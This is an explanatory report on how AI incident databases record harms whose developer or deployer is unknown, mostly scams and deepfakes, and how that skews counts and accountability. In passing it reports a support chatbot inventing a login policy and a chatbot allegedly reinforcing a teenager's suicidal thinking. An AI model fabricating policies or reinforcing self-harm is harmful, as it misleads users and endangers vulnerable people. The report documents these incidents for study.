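# AI incident records with no identifiable responsible party, and the accountability bias they create

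## What is an incident with no identifiable responsible party?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harming someone, or nearly does. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) found that public databases have recorded more than 9,000 such events since 2016. The databases draw mostly on news reports. Their records usually have one field for the organisation that made the system and another for whoever used it. Often one or both fields contain only a general word such as "scammers", which leaves the victim with nobody to pursue. The missing names may also mislead people who use the databases to learn who causes harm with AI, if the harms with a named party differ from those without one.

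One such case is *Incident 1681* in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive that editors compile from news reports and other open sources. In March 2025, a stranger messaged a retired man in Gwinnett County, Georgia, on WhatsApp and later talked him into trading cryptocurrency. He started small, saw gains of 50%, and once withdrew $20,000 without trouble, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Gwinnett couple warn others after losing $800K in cryptocurrency scam* (2025). When he tried to withdraw more in June, he found nothing there. He and his wife had lost $802,000. Police said the trading app was real but the scammers had made an AI-generated "ghost site" to manipulate what he saw on his screen, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia couple loses $800K in sophisticated cryptocurrency scam*. When the AIID added the case in September 2026, its editors still had no AI tool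 or developer to name.

Three facts are missing here: which tool made the site, who used it, and which legal person (a human being or a company that a court can summon) could answer for either. The police report lists a suspect under the name the stranger gave, but The Atlanta Journal-Constitution could not tell whether that name was real. Police had arrested nobody when the paper went to press.

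One of these facts can be known without the others. When a law firm files a brief full of invented citations, everyone knows who used the AI, but the firm may never disclose which product it was. A generator's logo on a fake video identifies the product, but if the video was posted from a throwaway account, the user may remain unknown. A product or subsidiary name must also be traced to a legal person. To match incidents to the securities filings of American-listed companies, Allmendinger and colleagues had to connect each product brand or subsidiary to the company that owned it at the time. For AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own through other software, this tracing may lead to no one. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats an agent with no identifiable human owner as the hardest case.

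### The parties to an incident

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated. "Alleged" means that the editors record what public sources claim without ruling on whether it is true. "Implicated" is weaker than "responsible". The editors consider a system implicated unless the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. This applies even if the system worked exactly as its maker intended and a criminal misused it.

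The *developer* is whoever built, trained, supplied or materially produced the technology. The *deployer* is whoever selected, operated, authorised or intentionally used it in the event. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) quotes an earlier version of the guide that described deployers only as those responsible for the system once it is in use. The newer wording includes attackers and ordinary users, so the scammers in Incident 1681 are the deployers.

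Under Article 3 of the EU's AI Act, a person who uses an AI system privately is not a deployer. Allmendinger and colleagues followed this definition when they sorted their incidents, so they would not count a pupil who makes a fake nude image of a classmate at home as a deployer, although the AIID would. They coded the parties themselves instead of using the AIID's labels. In one incident, the AIID had listed hackers as deployers alongside Meta, whose AI system the hackers had exploited. Two counts of "unknown deployers" can therefore differ because they use different definitions, even if both are correct.

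*Responsible party* is the broader term, covering the developer, the deployer, and anyone else whom a victim, a regulator or a court could ask to answer for the harm. Being a responsible party in this sense does not imply guilt. WhatsApp carried the stranger's messages, and the AIID lists it among the implicated systems. It is not the deployer, because the editors give a platform that role only if it operated the AI itself. The couple might still reasonably ask what WhatsApp's owner could have done to stop the fraud.

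An incident is *unattributed* when its record names neither the developer nor the deployer. A general word like "scammers" does not count as a name. Many other records name the deployer but not the developer. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, the developer is unknown in almost half of reported incidents.

### Why a name is missing

The deployer in Incident 1681 is a stranger whom nobody outside the scheme has identified. Further investigation might still reveal who it was, and the police hope to link the transactions to other scammers.

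Some incident records name a party that nobody has shown to be responsible, so a name in a database is weaker evidence of responsibility than it appears. The AIID places the word "alleged" before every developer and deployer it lists. When a company settles a lawsuit without admitting anything, the editors still describe the wrongdoing as alleged. People who count incidents tend to drop this distinction and count a company that a plaintiff has accused the same as one that a court has found liable.

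Someone may also know the name but withhold it. The law firm with the invented citations presumably knows which chatbot its lawyers used. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to guess the developer in such cases from the firm's client list, the style of the output or the popularity of a product. Governments withhold names too. Providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU must report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. In these cases somebody has a record of the name, and a disclosure rule could make it public.

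Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, distinguish facts that are unavailable to an editor from facts that nobody can obtain. A fact may be impossible to obtain because a system's logs never captured it or because somebody destroyed the logs. They conclude that even mandatory reporting would leave some information missing.

In one example from 2023, students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that AI-generated nude images of female pupils had been shared in private group chats. Some students and staff said they had seen the images, but the police recovered none. Richards and colleagues say this hampered attempts to trace where the images came from or who had made them. The school's response included dealing with the deletion of the alleged images. Deleting such images protects the girls in them, but it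 can also remove the only means of tracing the person who made them.

An editor who finds no developer named in any news report often cannot tell whether a company is keeping quiet, the police have not investigated, or no identifying evidence remains.

### Not knowing who did it, and not knowing whom to blame

*Attribution* is the factual business of establishing which tool somebody used and who that somebody was. The *attribution gap* is the difference between the harms that occur and the harms that anyone can tie to a named party. Write *H* for the harms that occur, *R* for those that reach a public database, and *N* for those that reach it with a party's name attached. As seen from the database, the gap is

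*H* − *N* = (*H* − *R*) + (*R* − *N*).

Anyone with a copy of the database can count *R* − *N*, the recorded harms with no named responsible party, but not *H* − *R*, the unrecorded harms. The unrecorded harms may well be the larger group, because *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) states that news-based databases capture only a fraction of all AI harms.

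Philosophers discuss a different problem under a similar name. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, observed that people traditionally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. He argued that neither can in principle predict the behaviour of a machine that learns, so neither can fairly be blamed. Society must then either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do. One of his examples is a system that learns to recognise lung cancer in microscope images and may frighten healthy patients with false positives. The parties in that example are identifiable, because the hospital knows whose system it bought.

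The problem can arise without a machine. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, an overview of the debate, defines the gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility we can assign under the leading theories and how much we intuitively think we should assign. He gives the example of a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. An inquiry found the operating company extremely sloppy, but the courts could not find individuals seriously enough at fault to punish as severely as seemed appropriate. Da Silva explicitly distinguishes a responsibility gap from the difficulty of holding to account people who *are* morally responsible.

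The Georgia couple face that difficulty. Da Silva cites a test from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, on which a responsibility gap exists only if something less than a full moral agent does a thing, no one is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same would be. Incident 1681 fails the second condition, because whoever took $802,000 from the two pensioners is responsible under any theory of blame, even though we don't know who that is.

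The two gaps are also open to different objections. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that harm from an autonomous machine is either blameless or indirectly the fault of designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators. Even if they are right, the attribution gap remains, because one cannot blame a tool's designer without knowing which tool it was.

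The vocabulary is not settled, however. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes splitting the concept of a responsibility gap in two. One half, the "epistemic responsibility gap", is the challenge of identifying who is to blame. This is close to the attribution gap but not the same, since the ferry case shows that one can have the names and most of the facts and still not know whom to blame. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an AI agent might commit a crime for which no one is responsible, because users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over it. If the agent's owner is also untraceable, the victim faces both a responsibility gap and an attribution gap.

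It can also be unclear whether AI had anything to do with the harm. In Incident 1681, the claim that the site was AI-generated comes from FOX 5 Atlanta's account of what the police said. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution described fake screens and buttons but did not mention AI, and the AIID's editors noted that the sources differ on the technical details. A fraudster can also build a fake trading page by hand, so the couple would arguably have lost their money in much the same way without AI. If so, the event would fail the AIID's own test for inclusion. Paeth and colleagues point out that questions about what would have happened otherwise may never have an answer. These questions matter for attribution because, if the scammers used no AI, there is no unidentified AI developer to look for, and the record belongs in a database of frauds.

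### Accountability bias

*Accountability bias* occurs when data, scrutiny or sanctions focus on easily identified parties more than their share of the harm justifies. The term combines two claims that need separate evidence.

One accountability bias is that incident records overstate the share of harm caused by easily identified firms. If well-known firms and small-time fraudsters cause 50 harms each, and investigators identify who caused 45 of the firms' harms and 5 of the fraudsters', the *identification rate* is 90% for the firms and 10% for the fraudsters. Firms would then account for 90% of the harms with a named party, although they caused only half of all the harms.

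A firm can have many incidents without being a victim of bias. Mengesha and colleagues warn that raw counts mix how readily people report incidents, how widely a system is used, and how often it does harm per use. A company with a billion users may top the list because it causes a large share of the harm. The list would be unfair to that company only if its incidents were reported, or its name recorded, more readily than other companies'.

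Such differences can also arise for reasons unrelated to missing names. In *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, McGregor (2021) acknowledged a "company bias" in the early AIID. People at organisations partnered with the database had reported much of its original data, which helped put Google, Facebook, Amazon and others among the most-reported companies. Even so, more than half of the incidents involved systems from much smaller organisations. According to the current guide, prominent companies are still likely to be overrepresented. Showing that identifiability is the cause would require an estimate of the harm from a source outside the database, and a way to separate firms that are easy to name from firms that are merely famous.

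The other claim is that legislators, regulators and courts give nameable firms more attention than those firms' share of the harm warrants. Skewed data might lead them to do so, but they might equally read skewed data and focus elsewhere. Richards and colleagues studied 962 AIID incidents and found that having an identifiable responsible party was not associated with better accountability. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, seemed to create the most demand for new laws. The evidence is thin because it rests on 48 incidents that editors had tagged as having a response, and most of those tagged responses were not official statements from the developer or deployer. Still, it is enough to show that the claim about attention does not simply follow from the claim about data.

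Even with a complete count of AI harms, a legislature could still write rules only for large companies, because it can enforce rules and fines only against parties it can identify. Whether this is bias depends on why a party warrants attention. If attention should depend on how much harm a party causes, the legislature is biased. If it should depend on who can prevent the harm, a company whose tool is used by thousands of fraudsters may deserve more scrutiny than its own conduct justifies.

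## How do incident databases record an unknown party?

Incident databases have no agreed way to record a party whose name is missing. AIID editors have used more than a dozen labels containing the word "unknown" or "unnamed", and in 2026 they began replacing some of these with general terms such as "deepfake technology developers". The choice of label affects any count of who causes harm with AI, because the database groups its incidents by label.

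### From a news story to a record

In August 2025, girls at a middle school in Thibodaux, Louisiana, told a guidance counsellor that AI-generated nude images of pupils were going round, according to an Associated Press story by Hollingsworth and Brook (2025). Pupils had shared the images on Snapchat, which deletes messages seconds after someone views them, so the adults could not find any and the principal doubted they existed. That afternoon a 13-year-old girl saw a boy showing the images on the school bus. She attacked him, and the school district expelled her. Investigators eventually found fake nudes of eight pupils and two adults. The sheriff's office charged two boys, each with ten counts of disseminating AI-generated images, and withheld their names because of their ages. The article does not name the app that made the images.

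Anyone can submit such an article to the AIID through a web form. According to Atherton and McGregor, editors then save the article as a *report*, keeping its wording intact, and decide whether the database already covers the event. If it does not, they create an *incident*, a short record in their own words to which they can attach later reports. The article must show that AI played a part, but it need not identify the product. An editor created the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1315* (2025) on 24 December, two days after the Associated Press published the story, and the record later gained a second Associated Press article, *Report 6888*.

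Anyone can use the form, but few people do. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the AIID by May 2024. One of the four, Daniel Atherton, also edited Incident 1315 and co-wrote the guide.

The editor fills in four fields: the developer, the deployer, the harmed or nearly harmed parties, and the systems involved. A harmed party can be a person, a group, an institution, a property interest or a social system. In Incident 1315, harmed parties include the school's students, their families and "epistemic integrity", meaning people's ability to know what is true. Atherton and McGregor advise editors to enter victims as a group first and to name a private individual only if the name matters to the event. A missing name in the harmed-party field is therefore normal and protects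 someone, whereas in the developer and deployer fields it usually means the editor had no name to enter.

All four fields draw on one shared list of *entities*, which may be companies, people, products or general classes. Each entity has a page that lists its incidents. Editors assign the entities by hand, as Muzaffar, Thirumal Reddy and Bazargun (2025) explain in *Exploration of Entity Identification and Graph-based Relationship Curation*.

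### Withheld or unknown?

In March 2026, the developer field of Incident 1315 in the AI Incident Database listed "Unknown image generator developers" and "Unknown deepfake technology developers". By July, editors had replaced these with "Image generation technology developers" and "Deepfake technology developers". By December, "Image generation technology developers" had become "Synthetic image generation technology developers". No one had discovered anything new about the app, which the record still does not name.

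Both labels probably refer to the same company, since one app is enough to make a fake nude from a photograph. Atherton and McGregor recommend combining broad and specific classes when both help people find an incident. But anyone who adds up the entries in the developer field will count one unknown company twice.

The deployer field contains "Unnamed students at Sixth Ward Middle School". The sheriff's office is withholding the names of the two boys it charged. It charged them with spreading the images, but the AIID's deployer is the person who used the AI, and Hollingsworth and Brook do not report who that was. The girls accused one classmate and two students from other schools, so the person who used the app may not have attended Sixth Ward.

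The label may therefore cover two boys the authorities can name and a third person nobody has identified. The incident's description mentions the girl's expulsion but not the charges, so only readers who open the Associated Press article will learn that the authorities have any names. Investigators may also have identified the app from a student's phone without telling reporters. Atherton and McGregor give editors a template note for cases where nobody has publicly identified the developer, but notes are optional, and the one on Incident 1315 deals only with dates.

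One classification scheme on the AI Incident Database (AIID) distinguishes victims whose names nobody has entered from those whose names nobody could find. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University asks its annotators whether a harmed party is "potentially identifiable". According to the AIID, the answer is yes if the information exists and somebody could discover it, even if the annotator does not have it. The same question about deployers would distinguish a scammer whom the police might still trace from one who left no evidence. Annotators would need a further question to record that a sheriff's office already has the name.

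### What the labels do to a ranking

The AI Incident Database spreads incidents with an unknown party across many entity pages, whereas a company's incidents usually share one. Its *Unknown* page was still in use in July 2026. *Unknown actors* is separate from *Unknown actor*, which has two incidents, one in which a fake photo of a burning truck brought out firefighters in Manila and one involving a fake picture of the Canadian prime minister with Jeffrey Epstein. Pages for unidentified developers include *Unknown AI developers* and *Unnamed deepfake technology developers*, among others. Some labels apply to a single event. After somebody imitated the voice of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, in 2025, editors listed both *Unknown actors* and *Unknown actors impersonating Marco Rubio* as deployers.

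The same label can also cover quite different situations. The *Unknown* page includes a case in which a computer program reportedly fired an employee, who presumably knew who employed him. In another, Madison Square Garden used facial recognition to turn away lawyers, and only the developer is unidentified. The page also includes a 2024 robocall in which a fake Joe Biden urged New Hampshire Democrats to skip the primary, although the incident's description names the consultant who commissioned the recording, the man he hired to make it and the company that distributed it.

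Editors also seem to have swapped the fields by mistake in one incident on the *Unknown AI developers* page, entering a soldier accused of making illegal images as the developer and "Unknown AI developers" as the deployer. They used a separate entity, *none*, as the developer in a case where advertising firms had falsely claimed to use AI, so there was no developer to find.

The labels given to unnamed deployers can affect rankings such as Agarwal and Nene's, which used the AIID's data from May 2024. Tesla came first with 39 incidents, followed by Facebook with 36 and Google with 28. "Unknown" was fourth with 23, ahead of Amazon, OpenAI and the robotaxi company Cruise. If the deployers in another 17 incidents were entered only as "scammers", "hackers" or something similar, unnamed deployers together would have ranked above Tesla.

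Merging the labels would not produce a fair ranking either, because it would compare Tesla with many unrelated unknown parties without showing whether any one of them did more harm than Tesla did. It makes more sense to report the share of incidents with no named deployer next to the ranking, to show how much the ranking leaves out.

Companies can be split across pages as well. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to keep parent companies separate from their subsidiaries, and companies separate from their products. When a customer-support bot for the coding tool Cursor invented a login policy, the AI Incident Database listed both Cursor and its maker, Anysphere, as deployers, and added an "Unknown LLM developer" for the underlying language model. Someone who knows the industry can add Cursor's incidents to Anysphere's, but nobody can combine an unidentified person's incidents without knowing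 which ones involve that person. Muzaffar and colleagues used software to sort entities into 100 groups by the similarity of their wording. Such a method could group "unknown actor" with "unknown actors", but it could not show whether the same fraudster was behind two scams.

Atherton and McGregor recognise that generic "unknown" labels distort the totals, and they make replacing them a high priority. In the October 2026 version of their guide, they tell editors to enter a role that the source supports, such as "scammers", or to leave the name out if even the role is uncertain. "Scammers" is more informative than "unknown", but a class label alone no longer shows that a name is missing, because editors also use class labels when they know the company. For example, a crash involving a Waymo robotaxi gets both "Waymo LLC" and "Automated driving system developers". The *Deepfake technology developers*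 page includes the Westfield High School case, whose description identifies an app called Clothoff as an alleged source of the images.

A search for "unknown" developers would have returned Incident 1315 in March 2026 but not in July, although nothing more was known about the developer. Another entity is now called *Deepfake creators*, but its page's URL still contains "unknown". Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that renaming and merging entities can change the totals without any new incident. Counting unattributed incidents reliably requires checking each record for a specific name in either the developer or the deployer field.

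### How other databases handle a missing name

Three other projects do similar work. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository is a public spreadsheet. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The MIT AI Incident Tracker reanalyses the AIID's data.

| Database | How incidents get in | Fields for a responsible party | How an unknown party appears |
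|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Editors review public submissions | Developer and deployer | As a label from a list that editors can extend, or as a blank |
| AIAAIC | Editors review public submissions | Developer and deployer | Unclear; either a typed label or a blank is possible |
| OECD monitor | Software collects news stories | Unclear | Unclear |
| MIT tracker | A language model classifies the AIID's reports | "Alleged entities" | As a value, "unknown", in its summary of developers |

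In 2022, AIAAIC's only field for a responsible party was "Operator(s)", according to Turri and Dzombak (2022) in *Why We Need to Know More*. By the time Agarwal and Nene compared AIAAIC with the AIID, it had separate fields for the developer and the deployer. It also recorded the country, sector and purpose of each system, which the AIID did not, but it had no field for harmed parties. Agarwal and Nene do not report what AIAAIC's editors enter when they have no name. A typed "unknown" would suggest that somebody had looked for one, whereas an empty cell might mean that nobody had. AIAAIC had also submitted 25 of the AIID's incidents, so agreement between the two databases is weaker evidence than it would be if they had collected their cases separately.

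The OECD monitor uses software to find and classify news stories, and Agarwal and Nene noted that it did not accept submissions from the public. They left it out of their comparison of fields, so their work does not show how it treats a missing name. Automation lets the monitor cover more news than a handful of editors could read, but it cannot supply a name that is missing from the news coverage.

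The MIT tracker has the same limitation, because it collects no incidents of its own. MIT uses a language model to sort 1,600 AIID incidents by risk, cause and severity of harm. The tracker's summary of developers includes an "Unknown" category. The tracker also assesses the quality of the information behind each incident, which could help users spot poorly documented incidents. MIT has spot-checked the model's classifications but has not completed a systematic validation.

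The AIID displays some machine-made classifications that use MIT's categories. For Incident 1315, the field for the entity that caused the harm contains "Human", which means that a person, not a malfunctioning system, was the main cause. Because this field can be filled in without anyone knowing who the person was, researchers can't use a count of filled-in fields to determine how often the person was identified.

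### Recording how certain a fact is

Paeth and colleagues, who run and edit the AIID, acknowledge that its core editing method does not explicitly address uncertainty about the facts. The developer field can look the same whether the editor merely lacks the name or nobody can obtain it. They suggest that others can add measures of confidence after the editors have finished. The admission is credible because it comes from the editors themselves, but they do not estimate how often each kind of uncertainty occurs.

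Their example of such a measure is the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, a scheme for analysing why an AI system failed. Annotators record what the system was for, which techniques it used and what technical fault led to the harm. They mark each answer as "known" or "potential", and save the supporting passage and their reasoning. Suppose a news report establishes that a car's software mistook the moon for a traffic light, but does not describe the software. An annotator could mark the misidentification as known and the type of image-recognition model as potential. If the manufacturer later published the details, another annotator could change the model type to known.

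By 2024, annotators had applied the scheme to 188 of the AIID's more than 750 incidents. Its labels describe technical causes, not the people or companies involved. The scheme also fits deepfakes and other misuse poorly, as Paeth and colleagues acknowledge, because the system may have worked as intended. The deployer is often unknown in these incidents.

Extending the "potential" label to names would be risky. An expert can reasonably infer a likely technique from the way a system failed, but someone guessing at the developer of an unidentified image generator would probably choose a product they had heard of. A field for "potential developers" could therefore add incidents to the totals of famous firms. Atherton and McGregor's ban on such guesses avoids this problem. Recording why a name is missing would be safer. An editor could mark the charged boys' names as withheld by the authorities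 and the app as not reported, without accusing anybody.

The framework that Mengesha and colleagues published in 2026 is more explicit about uncertainty, but it classifies trends in harm, not the parties to an incident. An analyst begins with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, what counts as a harmful event and over what period. For example, the analyst could ask how many American pupils whose classmates can use image generators become the subject of fake nudes each year. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two periods to see whether harm per exposure is rising. If exposure and harm per exposure are both growing, the trend is "escalating". Other combinations are "mitigating", "concentrating" or "receding". If the plausible estimates span more than a factor of a hundred, or experts cannot agree on a range, the analyst declines to give an estimate and the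 trend is "unclassifiable".

The framework does not require the responsible party's name, so it is useful for harms by unknown parties. Incident 1315 would add eight pupils to the total even if nobody ever identified the app. The framework also avoids treating every record as one harm. In a case study of chatbots and self-harm, a language model found 12 AIID incidents from 2025 that fully matched the question. It estimated that these incidents, which an entity page would count as 12, represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations.

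The framework is less useful for questions about a particular company. If an analyst asked how many pupils had been the subject of fake nudes from one named app, Incident 1315 might belong in the answer, but it could count only as a partial match, a record that fits only part of the question. Mengesha and colleagues suggest a high ratio of partial to full matches may mean the question is too specific. An analyst who broadened it to cover all apps would get a fuller count of victims, but would no longer be asking whose app it was.

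## How many records lack a named party, and for which harms?

About one record in ten in the AIID names neither the developer nor the deployer. Estimates of the share that don't name a developer range from under 29% to almost half. Names are missing mostly from records of deepfakes and scams. FBI figures suggest that at least 98% of the AI-related complaints Americans made in 2025 have no incident record of their own.

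The one-in-ten figure comes from Richards and colleagues, who downloaded the database's 962 incidents and 4,743 attached news reports on 10 March 2025. They used the developer and deployer fields to sort the incidents by whether each party was known and, if both were, whether they were the same organisation. They counted deployer entries such as "unknown-hacker" as unknown. They found both parties in 71.5% of incidents, and in almost 45% the two were the same organisation. They found neither party in 9.4%, or about 90 incidents. That leaves 19.1%, or about 184 incidents, with exactly one party missing.

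At most 28.5% of incidents lacked a known developer, assuming the developer was the missing party in all 184 cases. Yet MIT, whose tracker uses the same database, puts the share at almost half. Booth (2026) reports in the TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown developer.

### Why the counts differ

Some of the gap between 9.4% and almost half exists because the two figures measure different things. The 9.4% includes only incidents that lack both names, while MIT's figure includes any incident that lacks the developer's name. For example, a court in Quebec sentenced a man for making synthetic child abuse images, so the user is known, but the AI Incident Database listed the maker of his tool under "Unnamed deepfake technology developers". This difference in what the figures measure is certain, but it cannot explain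 why MIT's figure is higher than 28.5%.

Growth in scams and deepfakes since March 2025 could explain some of the rest. According to MIT, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, after a sharp rise since 2022. But growth alone would explain the rest only if 77% of the newer incidents had an unknown developer, which is unlikely given Booth's figure of "more than a third" since 2023. The 77% figure is based on 48% of the 1,600 incidents in MIT's tracker, or 768, lacking a known developer. At most 274 of those could be among the 962 incidents that Richards and colleagues studied, which leaves 494 among about 638 newer ones.

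MIT's language model may also miss developers whom the news reports name. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes how the model classifies incidents but does not explain where the developer's name comes from. His spot-checks suggested that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents, but that rate may not apply to developers' names, which usually aren't a matter of judgement. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more formal test, in which two experts and eight language models classified the same ten incidents. The best model matched the experts' level of agreement after some changes to its instructions. The test did not cover the developer field, so the model's error rate there remains unknown.

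Richards and colleagues may also have counted vague labels such as "deepfake technology developers" as known parties. They give only one example of how they recoded a label, so readers can't rule this out from the paper. But they would have had to make this mistake in about 190 incidents to account for the gap with MIT. They treated the Westfield High School case, which now carries the "deepfake technology developers" label, as having no known party. Many of the vague labels also still contained the word "unknown" when they did their work, because editors began replacing those labels only in 2026. Anyone who repeats the count today is more likely to make this mistake.

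The most likely explanation may be that MIT's percentage refers only to incidents whose developer is among the ten most frequently reported. MIT reports that OpenAI accounts for 14% of this group and Meta for 10%. The ten shares must add up to at least 100%. If all ten were named companies, the eight below Meta would need to average 9.5% each, almost as much as Meta. It is more plausible that "unknown" is one of the ten and makes up almost half of the group. Its share of all incidents would then be smaller. If the ten covered 60% of the database, for instance, the developer would be unknown in about 29% of incidents, close to the ceiling from Richards and colleagues.

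This is an inference, and MIT's wording fits either reading. But deepfakes were rarer before 2023, so a share of at most 28.5% up to early 2025 is easy to reconcile with a share of more than a third since 2023. Neither figure is easy to reconcile with a share of almost half for the whole database.

### Harms with and without a name

Richards and colleagues found neither party in roughly 90 incidents. Of these, 80% involved deepfakes, most of them shared anonymously on social media. The researchers also count 44 attempted or successful scams under the same heading, and nearly all of them used deepfakes.

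In voice-clone scams, the victim usually has only a phone call as evidence. Two Canadians heard a voice they took to be their son's, and a man posing as his lawyer asked them for legal fees. In a case on the AI Incident Database's *Unknown fraudsters* page, a father arranged a Google Pay transfer after hearing what sounded like his son pleading for help, and discovered the fraud only when he contacted his son. Police might trace the caller through a payment account, but the victim can't tell from the voice which program produced it.

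Investment and romance frauds last longer and leave more messages, but the senders use false identities. The AI Incident Database's *Unknown scammer* page describes a Vietnam War veteran near Chicago who lost $10,000 to someone imitating Elon Musk. He received dozens of messages, with fake voice memos and a caller ID that read "Elon Musk". Richards and colleagues cite the case of a French interior decorator who sent $850,000 to someone posing as Brad Pitt over 18 months. Reports of these frauds often name a company, but it tends to be the one that carried the messages. Daniel Atherton, the database's editor, told Booth that Meta gets implicated when scams circulate on Facebook or Instagram, while nobody reports which tools the scammers used.

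Sexual deepfakes are different because the maker is often someone the victim knows. The AI Incident Database includes cases in which the alleged maker was a teacher, a classmate or a friend from university. Schools and police may therefore learn who made the images, even if they withhold the name, and the tool is more likely than the maker to stay unidentified. However, when girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo found that someone had used an app to make fake nude images of them, the reports identified neither the app nor the user clearly enough for Richards and colleagues to count either as known.

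Whether the record of a political deepfake names a responsible party depends largely on whether that person wants to hide. A fake video showing Moldova's economy minister, Dumitru Alaiba, in compromising situations appeared during an election campaign in 2024, and the AI Incident Database attributes the technology to "Unknown AI developers". By contrast, the American congressman Derrick Van Orden himself reportedly posted deepfakes of his opponent, and the database lists the tool as Grok Imagine.

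Records of car crashes almost always name a responsible party. Richards and colleagues found 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes, all in the group where one company was both developer and deployer. The AI Incident Database's *Tesla* page includes a driver who died in Florida in 2016 when his Model S, on Autopilot, hit a lorry. The car's maker could be identified without forensic work. Records of chatbots harming their own users also almost always name a party. In one incident on the database's *Large language model developers* page, the parents of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon knew he had been talking to ChatGPT and allege that it reinforced his suicidal thinking before he died.

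In all these cases, the victim or someone close to them had chosen the product. Consistent with this, Richards and colleagues found that when an AI system harmed its users, the developer and deployer were often the same company. In their data, the developer could not be identified in 32% of incidents that harmed people who had not signed up for the system but encountered it while doing something else, such as applying for a job. Someone who receives a deepfake has even less reason to know what made it.

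Incidents are also shifting towards the kinds of harm whose records lack a named party. Since 2023, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those from autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined, according to Booth. Reports of malicious actors using AI have risen eightfold since 2022, and malicious use is now the largest category in the tracker. MIT classifies the vast majority of it as fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

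### What victims tell the FBI

A victim can report a crime without knowing who did it, so complaint data include harms with no named culprit. In the United States, victims of online crime can complain to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). It received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Of these, 22,364 complaints, with losses of $893,346,472, carried the label "AI Related". The annual report had not included such a figure before, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

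The FBI applies the label when the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)". Nobody has to confirm that the criminals used AI, identify the tool or name a suspect. The tables sort AI-related complaints by type of crime, not by product or perpetrator. Some of the main types are below, with average losses calculated from the FBI's totals.

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | Losses | Average loss |
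|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $145,100 |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | $1,700 |
| Harassment and stalking | 763 | $1.4 million | $1,900 |
| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | $18,200 |
| Romance and family-emergency scams | 626 | $19.0 million | $30,400 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $224,100 |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the money lost. Complaints are harder to break down by type, because the listed types add up to only 13,496, about 60% of the AI-related total.

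The label can overcount, because a victim of a fake trading scheme called "Quantum AI", a name that appears in the AIID, would refer to AI simply by naming the scheme. It can also miss cases, since a victim who never suspects a cloned voice will not report one. The FBI thinks the undercount is large. Investment fraud of all kinds cost more than $8 billion, compared with $632 million for fraud with a reported link to AI, and the FBI concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the gap between the two figures does not prove it, since plenty of investment fraud needs no AI.

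Many victims never report their losses. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimated that online scams and crimes cost Americans $148.2 billion in 2025, over seven times what they reported to the FBI. According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the group put AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. This is also about seven times the FBI's figure for such fraud, which suggests that the group multiplied both FBI figures by the same factor. If so, the group assumed that victims of AI scams are as reluctant to report as other victims, and the $6.3 billion is not separate evidence about AI.

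### How few complaints become incidents

The AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025, according to the website Globaia, which cites Stanford University's AI Index. Even if each incident were a separate crime that an American victim reported to the FBI, they would account for only 1.6% of the 22,364 complaints.

The real share must be lower, because the 362 incidents from 2025 include car crashes, chatbot failures and events in other countries. Richards and colleagues counted 44 scams, about 5% of their 962 incidents. At that rate, about 17 of the 362 would be scams, or one for every 1,300 complaints. The figure of 17 is probably too low, because they counted scams only among incidents with no known party and scams have since become more common. If half of the 362 were scams, there would be one for every 124 complaints. A reasonable guess is that somewhere between one in a hundred and one in a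 thousand AI-related complaints has its own record in the AIID.

Recorded cases are unlikely to be typical because the database depends on news coverage, and a loss of $1,700, the average for AI-related extortion, rarely makes the news. The Georgia couple in Incident 1681 lost more than five times the average for an AI-related investment complaint.

Counting records also understates how many victims the database covers, because one record can cover a whole campaign. Incident 1824 in the AI Incident Database concerns a Taiwanese romance scam ring that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. That is nearly the number of AI-related complaints the FBI received in a year.

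Complaint data are much less helpful for the other harms with no named party. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images, but its sextortion figures do not separate fake images from real ones. The FBI has no category for political fakes, and a voter deceived by one has usually lost no money to report.

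## Does missing attribution distort the picture of who causes harm?

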